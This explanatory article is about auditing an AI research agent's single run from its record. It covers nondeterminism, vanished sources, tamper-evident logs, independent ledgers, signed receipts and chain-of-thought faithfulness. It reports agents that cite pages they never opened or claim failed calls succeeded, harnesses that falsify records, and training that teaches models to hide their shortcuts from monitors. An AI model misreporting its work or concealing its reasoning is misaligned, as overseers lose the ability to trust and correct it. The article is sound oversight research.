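# Checking an AI Agent's Research Without Running It Again

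## What has to be checked, and why a run often cannot be repeated

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model that answers a question by finding and reading sources, which it usually cites. It makes a plan, sends queries to a search engine, opens pages, takes notes and revises the plan, sometimes over hundreds of steps, whereas a plain chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, mostly under the name "deep research".

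Somebody then has to decide whether to rely on the answer. In most fields, the obvious way to test a doubtful result is to do the work again. Repeating a research agent's work is often impossible, and can be expensive when it is possible. An auditor therefore has to judge the answer from what a single run left behind.

### The loop and its notation

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) models a research agent's work as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarising. The agent first plans its actions, including the wording of its search queries, and an external search engine returns results. The agent then summarises the results into claims, which it uses to plan the next round. The final report is the last summary.

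A *run* is one complete execution of an agent on one question. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of how well language models grade research agents, represents a run as a question q, followed by T *steps* and an answer y. Each step t consists of the reasoning r_t that the model writes down, the tool call c_t (such as a search query or a request to open a page), and the tool's response s_t.

q → (r_1, c_1, s_1) → (r_2, c_2, s_2) → … → (r_T, c_T, s_T) → y

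The model writes r_t based on everything before it, uses r_t to choose c_t, and writes y from the question and all the steps. Only the responses s_t come from outside the model. An odd search result at step 2 can therefore affect every later step.

The *record* is whatever somebody stored from the run: messages, tool calls, responses and stated reasoning. Papers also call it a trace, a log or a trajectory. A *span* is a group of consecutive steps with one local aim, such as checking one source.

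### An invented example

The run below and its figures are invented. The question is which of five countries, A to E, had the largest fall in adult smoking from 2010 to 2020.

| Step | What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to look up A, B, C and D; leaves out E | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Opens A's national statistics | 20% in 2010, 14% in 2020 |
| 3 | Searches for B and reads the figures from a search snippet, without opening the page | 22% in 2010, 13% in 2020 |
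| 4 | Opens C's national statistics | 18% in 2010, 13% in 2020 |
| 5 | Opens D's national statistics | 25% in 2010, 17% in 2020 |
| 6 | Comes across a second source on B and does not follow it up | 15% in 2020 |
| 7 | Answers B and cites B's unopened page | – |

The answer key says B.

On the figures the agent used, smoking fell by 6 percentage points in A, 9 in B, 5 in C and 8 in D. If the second source is right, B's fall shrinks to 7 points and D overtakes it. (Taking each fall as a share of the 2010 rate does not rescue B: with 15% in 2020 its fall is 31.8%, a hair behind D's 32.0%.)

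### Correct and sound

An *outcome check* tests only the final answer or report. Here the run passes because y and the key are both B. A *process check* examines the recorded steps that led to the answer. In this run, those steps show that the agent never considered E, never opened the page it cites, and ignored a figure that would have overturned its answer.

A conclusion is *sound* if its plan covered the question, the gathered evidence supports its claims, and it would have changed had that evidence been different. The smoking run fails on coverage at step 1, because it looked at only four of the five falls and so could not establish which was largest. Its support is also shaky, because the 22% and 13% came from a snippet, the line or two of text under a link, which may have cut off a footnote about a change of definition or an age group. To test support, auditors usually break an answer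 into *atomic claims*, which each state one fact. "Smoking in B fell from 22% to 13%" contains two, one for each year, and the second source contradicts only the one about 2020. Step 6 also suggests that the conclusion did not depend on the evidence, since it stayed the same after the run found contrary evidence.

B is still the correct answer. If the key is right, E's fall was smaller than B's and the 13% was accurate, but the agent had gathered nothing that settled either point, so it was lucky. An agent can also cover all five countries, open every page, reconcile the two sources and still answer wrongly because a statistics office published a bad number. Soundness is a property of how the agent reached its answer, and it makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

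*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) concludes from more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains that evaluating outcomes cannot detect failures of reasoning of this kind. That is probably too strong for a long list of questions, because an agent with the habits of the smoking run won't keep getting the right answers by luck. But it holds for one answer to one question, which is what a user usually has. Many real questions also have no answer key, so the user can't even compare y with a known result.

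### What a replay would tell an auditor

*Replay* means executing a run again, from the start or from a later step, with the same inputs or deliberately changed ones. People use the word for at least three procedures, which help answer different questions.

*Playback* has the model work through the question again, but answers each recorded call with the stored tool response instead of a live one. This isolates the model from the web and tests whether it reaches B again from the same snippets and pages. Playback stalls when the model makes a call that wasn't recorded. For example, the model might do better this time and decide to open B's page, but the record doesn't contain that page because the original run never fetched it.

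One can also store the model's own outputs. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), which presents a system for mixing prompts with program code, notes that re-using cached model responses would make its executions deterministic. This helps with debugging but provides little evidence about the smoking answer, since the model makes no decision a second time. An auditor can also grade an old run again without any replay. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends keeping prompts, tool results, software versions and the reason a run ended, so that graders can re-grade it without repeating inference (running the model) and can tell a scientific failure from a broken server.

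A *fresh run* puts the same question to the agent with live tools. Fresh runs measure stability, meaning how often the agent answers B. They do not test the recorded run, because each has its own plan and pages. Ten fresh runs could all answer B and all leave out E.

Runs that reach the same decision can also differ in the steps they took. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled the same faulty trade record, which contained a negative price, three times. The agent decided to quarantine the record each time, but it called a simulated tool for escalating the case to a human in only one run. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would miss this difference.

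A *counterfactual test* is the kind of replay that bears directly on whether a conclusion would have changed. It runs the agent on altered evidence to see whether its answer changes as it should. For example, one could put 15% in the snippet on B and check whether the answer changes to D. *DRNOISE* (2026) does something similar by comparing the same agent under clean and misleading search conditions.

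### Identical inputs, different runs

Even an auditor with access to the same agent may not be able to repeat its run, and the first obstacle is the model itself. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, which in principle makes a run repeatable.

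In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent's runs repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the same tasks and found that success rates varied between runs, even at temperature 0. For one agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B, the reported variance was 0.7% at temperature 0.6 and 1.2% at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities and found that they shift between repeats of the same computation. The shifts are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. With hosted models, the arithmetic for one request can also depend on which other requests the provider's server is processing at the same time, and the customer cannot turn this off.

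How far does this reach into the answers? Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, put 20 research questions to an agent ten times each, at temperature 1. They turned the answer of each run i into a vector x_i with a single 1 in the place that stands for that answer and 0 everywhere else, and computed

V = 1 / (2n(n − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖²

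where n is the number of runs. Two runs with the same answer contribute 0 to the sum, and two runs with different answers contribute 2. V is therefore just the share of pairs of runs that disagree. It came to 0.62. Two runs of the same agent on the same question were more likely to disagree than to agree, although the search service was one designed to return the same results for the same query. With stricter output formats, and early search queries kept only where several independent attempts had proposed them, the figure fell to 0.38 and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. That is a real improvement, and it still leaves more than a third of pairs in disagreement.

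The same study shows that small differences grow because early steps affect the answer more than later ones do. In a separate experiment with a locally run model, the researchers set the temperature to 0.5 at one step and kept it at 0 at the others. Randomness at the first step gave an average answer variance of about 0.51, against 0.32 for randomness at the third. In the smoking example, whether E appears in the plan at step 1 affects the answer more than any later choice of words.

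Commercial agents that search the live web also produce different reports from run to run. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) tested Google's research agent by sending it the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026. The study compared reports by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items two reports share divided by the number of items that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things such as organisations, products and hacker groups. For cited web addresses it was just over 0.01, so two reports had almost no sources in common. The study used only one prompt and one system. Two different addresses can also carry the same information, so the low overlap in addresses overstates how much the underlying evidence differed.

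These results partly conflict. Zhai and colleagues found citations steadier than findings, and Pykälä and Kaski found named things steadier than citations. The most likely reason is that the search engine was close to fixed in one study and live in the other, though the measures and the type of question also differ. Live search results certainly vary. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training an open research agent, reports that the same query sent twice almost at once returned noticeably different results, and that the results differed even more after a week.

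A single new run proves very little to an auditor, whether it agrees or disagrees with the record. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, repeated the runs of two agents on 80 problems with new random noise in the data. A further run succeeded 70% of the time when the agent's first run had solved the problem (49 of 70 cases), compared with 6% when the first had failed (16 of 250). A success is therefore some evidence of what the agent can do, but nearly a third of the successes did not recur. In two of the domains that Ríos-García and colleagues studied, the chance that every trial succeeds fell below 5% within four to six trials.

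More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If ten fresh runs of the smoking question gave B seven times, the usual 95% interval for how often the agent answers B would be about 40% to 89%. Comparing two agents is harder. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a gain of two percentage points on a set of 500 tasks takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

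### Pages that vanish or change

Even if a model were perfectly repeatable, a later run would be searching a different web, because pages disappear and change. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023, as *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) reports. Scholarly references are not much more durable. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which a fifth of links had decayed, and a 2016 study in which more than three quarters of references pointed to pages whose content had since changed.

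*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) reports a measurement closer to the auditor's situation. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 4,795 web addresses cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers whose claims experts had checked against evidence passages in 2023. Judging by the status codes the web servers returned, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. But servers often send the code for success, 200, with an error page, a home page or an advertisement for the domain. Counting those, 16.0% no longer served the cited content. Another 25.7% refused the request. Zhang could check only 40.5% of the claim-source pairs against live, usable text.

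These figures come from a simple program that fetched pages from a single location, and a full browser would have loaded some of the pages that blocked it. Language models did most of the labelling, and people checked a small sample. An auditor with other tools will get different percentages, but should still expect many three-year-old citations to be inaccessible.

Among pairs where the page was still usable and the 2023 passage had supported the claim, 5.8% had silently drifted, meaning that the live page no longer supported the claim. Counting every page that returned a success code as the source, including error pages and robot checks, raised the apparent share to 21.9%. An auditor who makes that mistake will accuse agents of false citations nearly four times as often as the pages warrant.

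Suppose B's statistics office revises its series next year and the cited page then gives 15% for 2020. A new run might answer D, and a reader who follows the citation would find that it contradicts the report. Either check would compare the agent's answer with a version of the page that did not exist when it answered. Only the stored response s_3 could show that the snippet originally read 13%.

### What another run costs

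Ordinary web tasks are cheap to repeat. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports model fees of $166 to about $800 for 300 website tasks, depending on the agent, or roughly $0.55 to $2.70 a task. Long tasks cost much more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where agents work for hours at a computer's command line, the average attempt took 262.5 calls to the model, 94.3 minutes and an estimated $48.40. Repeating one such task ten times would cost nearly $500 and take almost 16 hours if the runs were done one after another. The first hour accounted for 18% of the cost and the third for 51%, because each step sends the whole growing history back to the model.

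*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that an AI research and development task cost an average of $3.90 with the cheapest model it tested and $89.90 with the most expensive, which was also the strongest. An auditor cannot save money by rerunning a task with a cheaper model, because that would test a different agent.

Few public figures exist on the cost of running research agents specifically, and some are anecdotal. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, one user reported paying around $200 a day for about 80 runs. Another user, Nicholas_Borg, reported in *Deep-research-max-preview-04-2026 consuming millions more tokens than it should?* that a single report used 23 million tokens and cost about $133, which he thought might be a fault. Nobody has verified either account. Some projects are too large for anyone to repeat just for an audit. *Long-Horizon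 Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a single agent-led project that took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours.

Reading a run costs far less than repeating it. *WebArena-Pro* used a *model judge*, a language model that grades an answer or a record, to assess all 300 tasks of a coding agent for less than $4, at most about 2.4% of what the runs cost. This low price explains why evaluators would much rather read runs than repeat them, but it does not make the judge reliable.

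### Retired models and private data

Even with enough money, a run may be impossible to repeat, because providers withdraw models and change hosted agents under the same product name. The user who complained about $200 a day was calling an agent whose identifier ended in "preview-12-2025", while the one Pykälä and Kaski tested ended in "preview-04-2026". Once a provider has switched off an old version, a new run tests its successor. Playback also fails, because it needs the old model even when every tool response has been saved.

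Lack of access can also prevent an auditor from repeating a run. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes an agent that draws on private enterprise data as well as the public web. An outside auditor without rights to the private data cannot retrieve it again, whatever the budget. Zhan and colleagues had a milder access problem. The commercial agents they wanted to study either had prohibitive fees for automated access or were available only through a web page without structured logs, and the researchers had to reconstruct the runs from the page's code.

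### Frozen collections as a partial remedy

Evaluators can remove one source of change by using stored material instead of the live web. BrowseComp is a set of hard factual questions that take many steps of browsing to answer. According to *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus replaces web search on those questions with a fixed local collection of documents. *WebArena-Pro* hosts its own copies of whole websites. With either approach, pages don't disappear, different agents search the same material, and an experimenter can alter one document knowing that the rest stayed the same.

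Even with a frozen collection, the model's own behavior varies between runs, and repeating a run is still expensive. *Agentic Aggregation* tested most of its benchmarks on random subsets because full runs cost too much. The collection also has to exist before the run starts, so it suits someone designing a test, who can include statistics for all five countries and see whether the agent looks for E. It doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished report, written last spring from the open web by a model that may no longer be available.

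## What the record of a run contains and what it proves

An auditor who cannot repeat a run has to work from its record, so every process check is only as reliable as that record. If the record leaves out the second source on country B, the auditor cannot tell from it that the agent ignored that source. Before judging how well the agent researched, the auditor has to establish whether the record is complete, whether anyone changed it, and whether its contents explain the answer.

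### What an auditor needs stored

The smoking run gives a fair idea of what is worth keeping.

| Stored item | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including the operator's hidden instructions | See whether somebody told the agent to look at only four countries |
| Model version and settings such as temperature | Know which model produced the answer |
| The wording of each query | Check whether the agent ever searched for E |
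| The full list of search results, with snippets | See that 22% and 13% came from a snippet, and which pages the agent could have opened |
| The text of each page as it reached the model | Compare a claim with the version the agent read |
| Messages between sub-agents (helpers that each do part of the work) | Find the point where a figure lost its footnote |
| Times, errors and empty results | Tell a search that found nothing from a search that never ran |

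A web address can't replace a saved copy of the page's text, because the page may change. People still skimp on page text more than on any other part of the record, because the address seems to be enough. A copy that the auditor downloads later may also differ from what the model read if the agent's software cut a long page short. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a test setup that stores unchangeable snapshots of sources and gives each document and passage a permanent identifier. The setup also records errors, empty results, retries and refusals of access as separate events.

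Failures need this much care because a model can write that an action succeeded when the call failed or never ran. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) therefore uses separate labels for calls that the software rejected before running and calls that ran and failed. If the smoking report had stated that no data existed for E, an empty search result would have given that statement some support, but a search that timed out would have given it none.

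### What providers and frameworks keep

Users of commercial research agents usually get much less than this. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct such agents' runs from web pages, and they call the resulting records "observable proxies" of the process that the provider exposes. The cautious term is appropriate because, if a rebuilt record contains no search for E, the agent may have skipped the search or the web page may not have displayed it.

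Running your own agent helps less than you might hope. The program that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and writes the record is called a *harness*. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) inspected the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log to which the software only adds entries, but the same software writes that log. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind.

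Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Whether a research agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

Zhao's remedy is to specify four things before anyone opens the log: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would show whether the agent followed it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent checks its sources" is too vague to test, but a testable version would be "In this run, the agent opened every page it cites, according to the log of the server that carried its web traffic." If the server's log was complete, the smoking run would fail that test because the log would show no request for B's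 page.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A log in an ordinary file proves little, since anyone with access can edit it. The standard protection starts with a *hash function* H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

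In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint covers the new log entry e_i and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here || means joining the two end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each h_i therefore depends on every entry up to i. The table shows three entries from the smoking run, with invented four-character fingerprints (SHA-256, a common hash, has 64 characters). The last column shows the fingerprints that would result if somebody later changed the 15% in entry 2 to 13% to hide the conflict between the sources.

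| i | Entry e_i | h_i as first written | h_i after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snippet on B: 22% in 2010, 13% in 2020 | 5d1a | 5d1a |
| 2 | Second source on B: 15% in 2020 | c07e | 28f3 |
| 3 | Answer: B | 91b4 | e66c |

An auditor recomputes the chain from the entries. If the editor changed only the text, entry 2 gives 28f3 instead of the logged c07e, which exposes the edit. If the editor also replaced c07e with 28f3, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored value, 91b4, no longer matches what the auditor computes. But if the editor recalculates entry 3 as well, the log is consistent again. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this quickly.

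A *digital signature* makes the rewrite harder. The writer of the log signs 91b4 with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't sign e66c, but the operator who holds the key can. The signature therefore doesn't protect the log from the operator, whom an auditor may have most reason to doubt.

Changes the operator makes to the log can also be detected, but only if an outside party receives the fingerprint 91b4 soon after the run and keeps it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, suggests write-protected storage or a public log. The outside party needs only the fingerprint and never sees the research, so it can't restore a lost log. If the operator deletes the stored pages, 91b4 still proves that a log existed, but it can't be used to find out what the pages contained.

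Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The plain chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed tampering with the last entry because, in their design, each entry's fingerprint is stored in the next entry, and the last entry has none after it. Sealing the log in batches of 100 exposed that tampering too. Someone could still prepare two complete, valid histories and show a different one to each auditor, and only fingerprints posted on a public blockchain exposed this.

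Batching also helps when the material is confidential, because the operator can prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 without revealing the other 99. The recorder builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root is left. For the proof, the operator reveals the entry and seven fingerprints from the tree.

### Why an event that nobody logged stays invisible

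Suppose the harness never wrote entry 2, so the log goes directly from the snippet to "Answer: B". The chain is still valid, the signature is genuine and the outside copy matches, because all three were made from a log that never included the second source.

Zhao proves that the log alone cannot establish whether it is complete. Suppose that in one possible history the agent found only the snippet, while in another it also found the second source but the harness left that out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Complete" would be false in the second history and "incomplete" would be false in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong. The same argument applies to any claim that something did *not* happen during a run, such as "the agent saw no contrary evidence".

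Dai and colleagues showed the problem by adding a hash chain to the coding tool aider's own record, then making aider falsify that record as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though aider had left out a reply from the model in 14 of them and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. The same study found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, records from 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked calls that the model had made. Nothing in such a record shows that calls are missing. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

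An attentive reader cannot reliably tell that a record has been altered. When the researchers altered 115 records with some care, one model judge flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered copies.

### A second writer

The solution is to keep a record independent of the harness. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program outside the harness to store every request to the model, every reply, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared this log with the harness's record to find omissions, which appear only in the log, and fabrications or rewrites, which appear only in the harness's record.

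With all rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no fabrications in 84 clean records but found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions after seeing the data. The model provider's own stored copies of 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte, so checking the ledger against those copies would have revealed tampering, even by the operator.

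The experiments used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. For a research agent, a logger separate from the harness would need to record web traffic as it arrives, before the harness can change it. Suppose a faulty harness changes 15% to 13% before passing a page to the model. The harness's record and the log of model traffic will both show 13%, and only the log of incoming web traffic will show 15%. The researchers built a comparable case in which their harness reported a failing software test as passed. The log of model traffic contained the false result, but the separately logged exit code exposed it in all 11 runs in which the test failed.

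With a hosted agent, the model, the harness and the search tool may all run on one company's servers. In that case, a customer cannot put a logging program between them, and only the provider can arrange for a second program to record the run.

### Proof that a page was really fetched

A less demanding safeguard is a signed receipt for each tool call, though how much the receipt proves depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs fingerprints of a call's input and output with a key that the model does not have. This exposes a model's false report that it searched for E, but the harness could still sign false receipts. *Epistemic Guard* moves the signing to a separate process. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives the call sign the receipt. This is much stronger evidence, but it requires every search engine and statistics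 office to take part.

An ordinary secure web connection does not by itself leave proof of what the agent fetched. It lets the agent check that it is talking to the right server, but both ends hold the keys that protect the page in transit, so the agent's operator could make up a convincing transcript afterwards.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways around this. The first uses a *notary*, an independent party that jointly runs the agent's end of the connection with it. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the agent can read the page. When the connection closes, the notary signs a fingerprint of the whole exchange. The agent's operator can later reveal a passage, and an auditor can confirm that it came from the server the agent connected to.

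The second way is to send the request through a program in an *enclave*, a region of a processor that the chip shields even from the machine's operating system. When the program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of it. As *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains, a key built into the platform then signs that fingerprint together with a fingerprint of the input and response. An auditor who knows the honest program's fingerprint can tell whether that program handled the request. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the enclave's design, up-to-date reference fingerprints and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

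Either proof could establish that B's statistics office sent a page containing "13%". The page could still be wrong, and the model might not have used it. An operator can also obtain proofs for ten pages and show an auditor only nine, so omission is as much a problem here as in any other log.

### What the protection costs

Systems that protect a log on the operator's own machine add very little. Proving where a page came from can be expensive.

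| System | Measured overhead |
|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, full protection | 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging; 512 bytes against 272 |
| *Notarized Agents* | About 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and 467 bytes per call |
| Dai and colleagues, outside ledger | 1.08 times the size of the records it checks; 2.78 times as they stored it |
| Grigor and colleagues, enclave | 1–20% more time per call |
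| Grigor and colleagues, notary | 15–80% more time for the first message; roughly 2 to 7 times the direct time by the 32nd |

At Bindschaedler and colleagues' rates, recording a run of 300 steps would take about 14 milliseconds and 154 kilobytes, plus space for the stored pages. Posting the run's three batch fingerprints on a cheap blockchain network would cost less than a cent at the fees they assume. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording takes 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, but this still allows about 44,600 events a second, far more than any research agent produces.

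The figures for notaries are less reassuring. Grigor and colleagues tested notaries on short messages to language models, with replies of about one kilobyte. The public notary they used allowed 16 kilobytes of download per connection, and their own notaries allowed 64. Many web pages are larger than 64 kilobytes, and a statistical yearbook in PDF is larger still. For now, notaries look practical for a few decisive sources but not for every page a research agent opens.

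### Whether the stated reasoning explains the answer

Suppose the record is complete and unaltered, and at step 6 the model wrote, "The second source is less authoritative, so I will keep 13%." The record proves that the model wrote this sentence, but not that this is why the answer stayed at B. The model might have answered B whatever it found, and given a respectable reason because its training text is full of them.

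Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* when it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) studies faithfulness in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. It describes earlier tests in which experimenters cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the missing half probably did not affect the answer.

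In the other common test, the experimenter plants a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The experimenter then picks one of the other options at random and asks again, adding a line that says a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Often the reasoning contains arguments for the new answer on its merits but no mention of the professor.

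Models differ a good deal on these tests. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. The study also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well a reader can learn from the text what drove the model. Reasoning can look faithful but still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor, and monitorability varies sharply between model families.

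Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable. An auditor who relies on one model's reasoning therefore has to test again whether the next model's reasoning can be relied on.

### The case for reading it anyway

Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action that the model proposes but deliberately omit its reasoning, because reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may fall under contracts that forbid logging it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that instead stores a justification with each proposed action and checks whether the two are consistent. In a test on cloud-computing commands, fixed policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals, and the consistency checks rejected the remaining 7%.

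For research agents, He and Yu seem to have the stronger argument. The hint test sets a demanding standard, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's suggestion may tip a close decision that still rests mostly on the written argument. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it. The study used small models with three to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how the large models in research agents behave.

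It is also harder for an agent to do a long task while keeping misleading notes, because its notes are partly its working memory. A model answering one exam question may be able to do all the work internally, whatever it writes down. But a research agent that notes B's 13% at step 3 and needs it at step 7 has to get the figure from the text it carries forward.

Auditors can learn the most from an agent's stated reasoning by giving its admissions more weight than its claims. "I have not opened this page but will cite it" is strong evidence of a fault, because there is little reason for a model to write that if it isn't true. "I have verified this on the official page" is almost no evidence until the auditor finds the fetch in the record. Model judges are poor at telling an agent's word from other evidence. In Dai and colleagues' study, three judges marked which of the passages they quoted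 rested on more than the agent's own words, and they overstated the share by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Admissions are useful only as long as models keep making them. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers may be tempted to let the grader read the reasoning too and deduct points when it shows the model planning a shortcut.

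A made-up example shows the danger. Suppose an agent that opens every page gets an acceptable answer 70% of the time. Another agent guesses from snippets, as in the smoking run, and gets one 80% of the time because it has time for more searches. The grader gives 1 point for an acceptable answer and deducts 0.5 whenever the agent admits in its reasoning that it guessed.

| Behaviour | Average score |
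|---|---|
| Opens every page | 0.70 |
| Guesses from snippets and writes so | 0.30 |
| Guesses from snippets and does not mention it | 0.80 |

Training favours the last row because attempts that happen to leave out the admission score higher, and so become more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The grader would then report that guessing had nearly vanished, when the agent was still guessing as often as before and auditors no longer had the sentences that used to reveal it.

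Deducting the points for the guessing itself removes this incentive. If the grader compares the cited addresses with a log of fetched pages, guessing from snippets loses the model 0.5 points whether or not it mentions the guess, and opening every page becomes the best of the three options. This works for faults that show up in the tool calls. An agent's private reason for preferring one source to another doesn't show up there, so to find it an auditor still depends on reasoning that nobody has trained the model to make look better.

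## Checking the final answer

An auditor who has no record of the run, or no time to read one, can still do an outcome check. This needs only the answer and something outside the run to compare it with, such as an answer key, a list of criteria, an expert's judgement, the answers from other runs or the rules of logic. The smoking run passes a check against its answer key.

### Matching an answer key

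A program or a model judge grades a report by extracting its final answer and comparing it with an answer key. This takes seconds, and the auditor doesn't need the record or any knowledge of the subject.

Checking the final answer also leaves the agent free to choose its method. Suppose a second agent skips the national statistics offices and finds one international table that covers all five countries. A grader whose checklist includes "open each country's statistics" would mark this agent down, although its method is better, while a grader with an answer key would give it full marks.

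In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call automatic checks of this kind objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. But they work only where somebody can define success in advance. Answer keys for factual questions also go out of date. When a statistics office revises a figure, graders keep accepting the old answer until somebody updates the key.

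### What follows from a right answer

How much should a right answer raise an auditor's confidence that the run was sound? Let p be the share of an agent's runs that are sound. Let a be the probability that a sound run gives the right answer, and b the probability that an unsound run does. Then a share pa of all runs is both sound and right, and a share (1 − p)b is unsound and right anyway. The chance that a right answer came from a sound run is therefore

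P(sound | right) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table applies this to 100 runs with p = 0.6 and a = 0.95. Of the 60 sound runs, 57 give the right answer and 3 do not.

| b | Right answers from unsound runs | P(sound, given a right answer) | P(sound, given a wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 57/61 = 0.93 | 3/39 = 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 57/77 = 0.74 | 3/23 = 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 57/89 = 0.64 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
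| 0.95 | 38 | 57/95 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Before looking at the answer, the auditor would have put the chance that the run was sound at 0.60. In the last row, a right answer leaves that chance at 0.60, because careless runs are right as often as careful ones.

So a lot depends on b, which auditors seldom know. It is low when there are many plausible wrong answers and no shortcut to the right one, and high when there are few options or careless work usually succeeds. The smoking run had plausible figures for four of the five countries, so its b was probably well above the 0.2 for a blind guess.

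An answer key is more useful for detecting unsound runs than for confirming sound ones. With b = 0.5, a right answer raises the probability that a run is sound from 0.60 to 0.74, while a wrong answer lowers it to 0.13.

Asking more questions helps if the agent's habits are stable. Each right answer multiplies the odds of soundness by a/b, which is 1.9 when b = 0.5. If an agent were either sound on every question or unsound on every question, five right answers in a row would raise the probability that it is sound to 0.97. Real agents are careful on only some questions, so a high score on a long list is weak evidence about any one run.

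*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning in school mathematics. It compared *outcome supervision*, which trains a model on whether its final answer is right, with *process supervision*, which trains it on whether each step is right. The two produced similar rates of wrong answers, but getting the steps right required process supervision or a trained grader that imitated it. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

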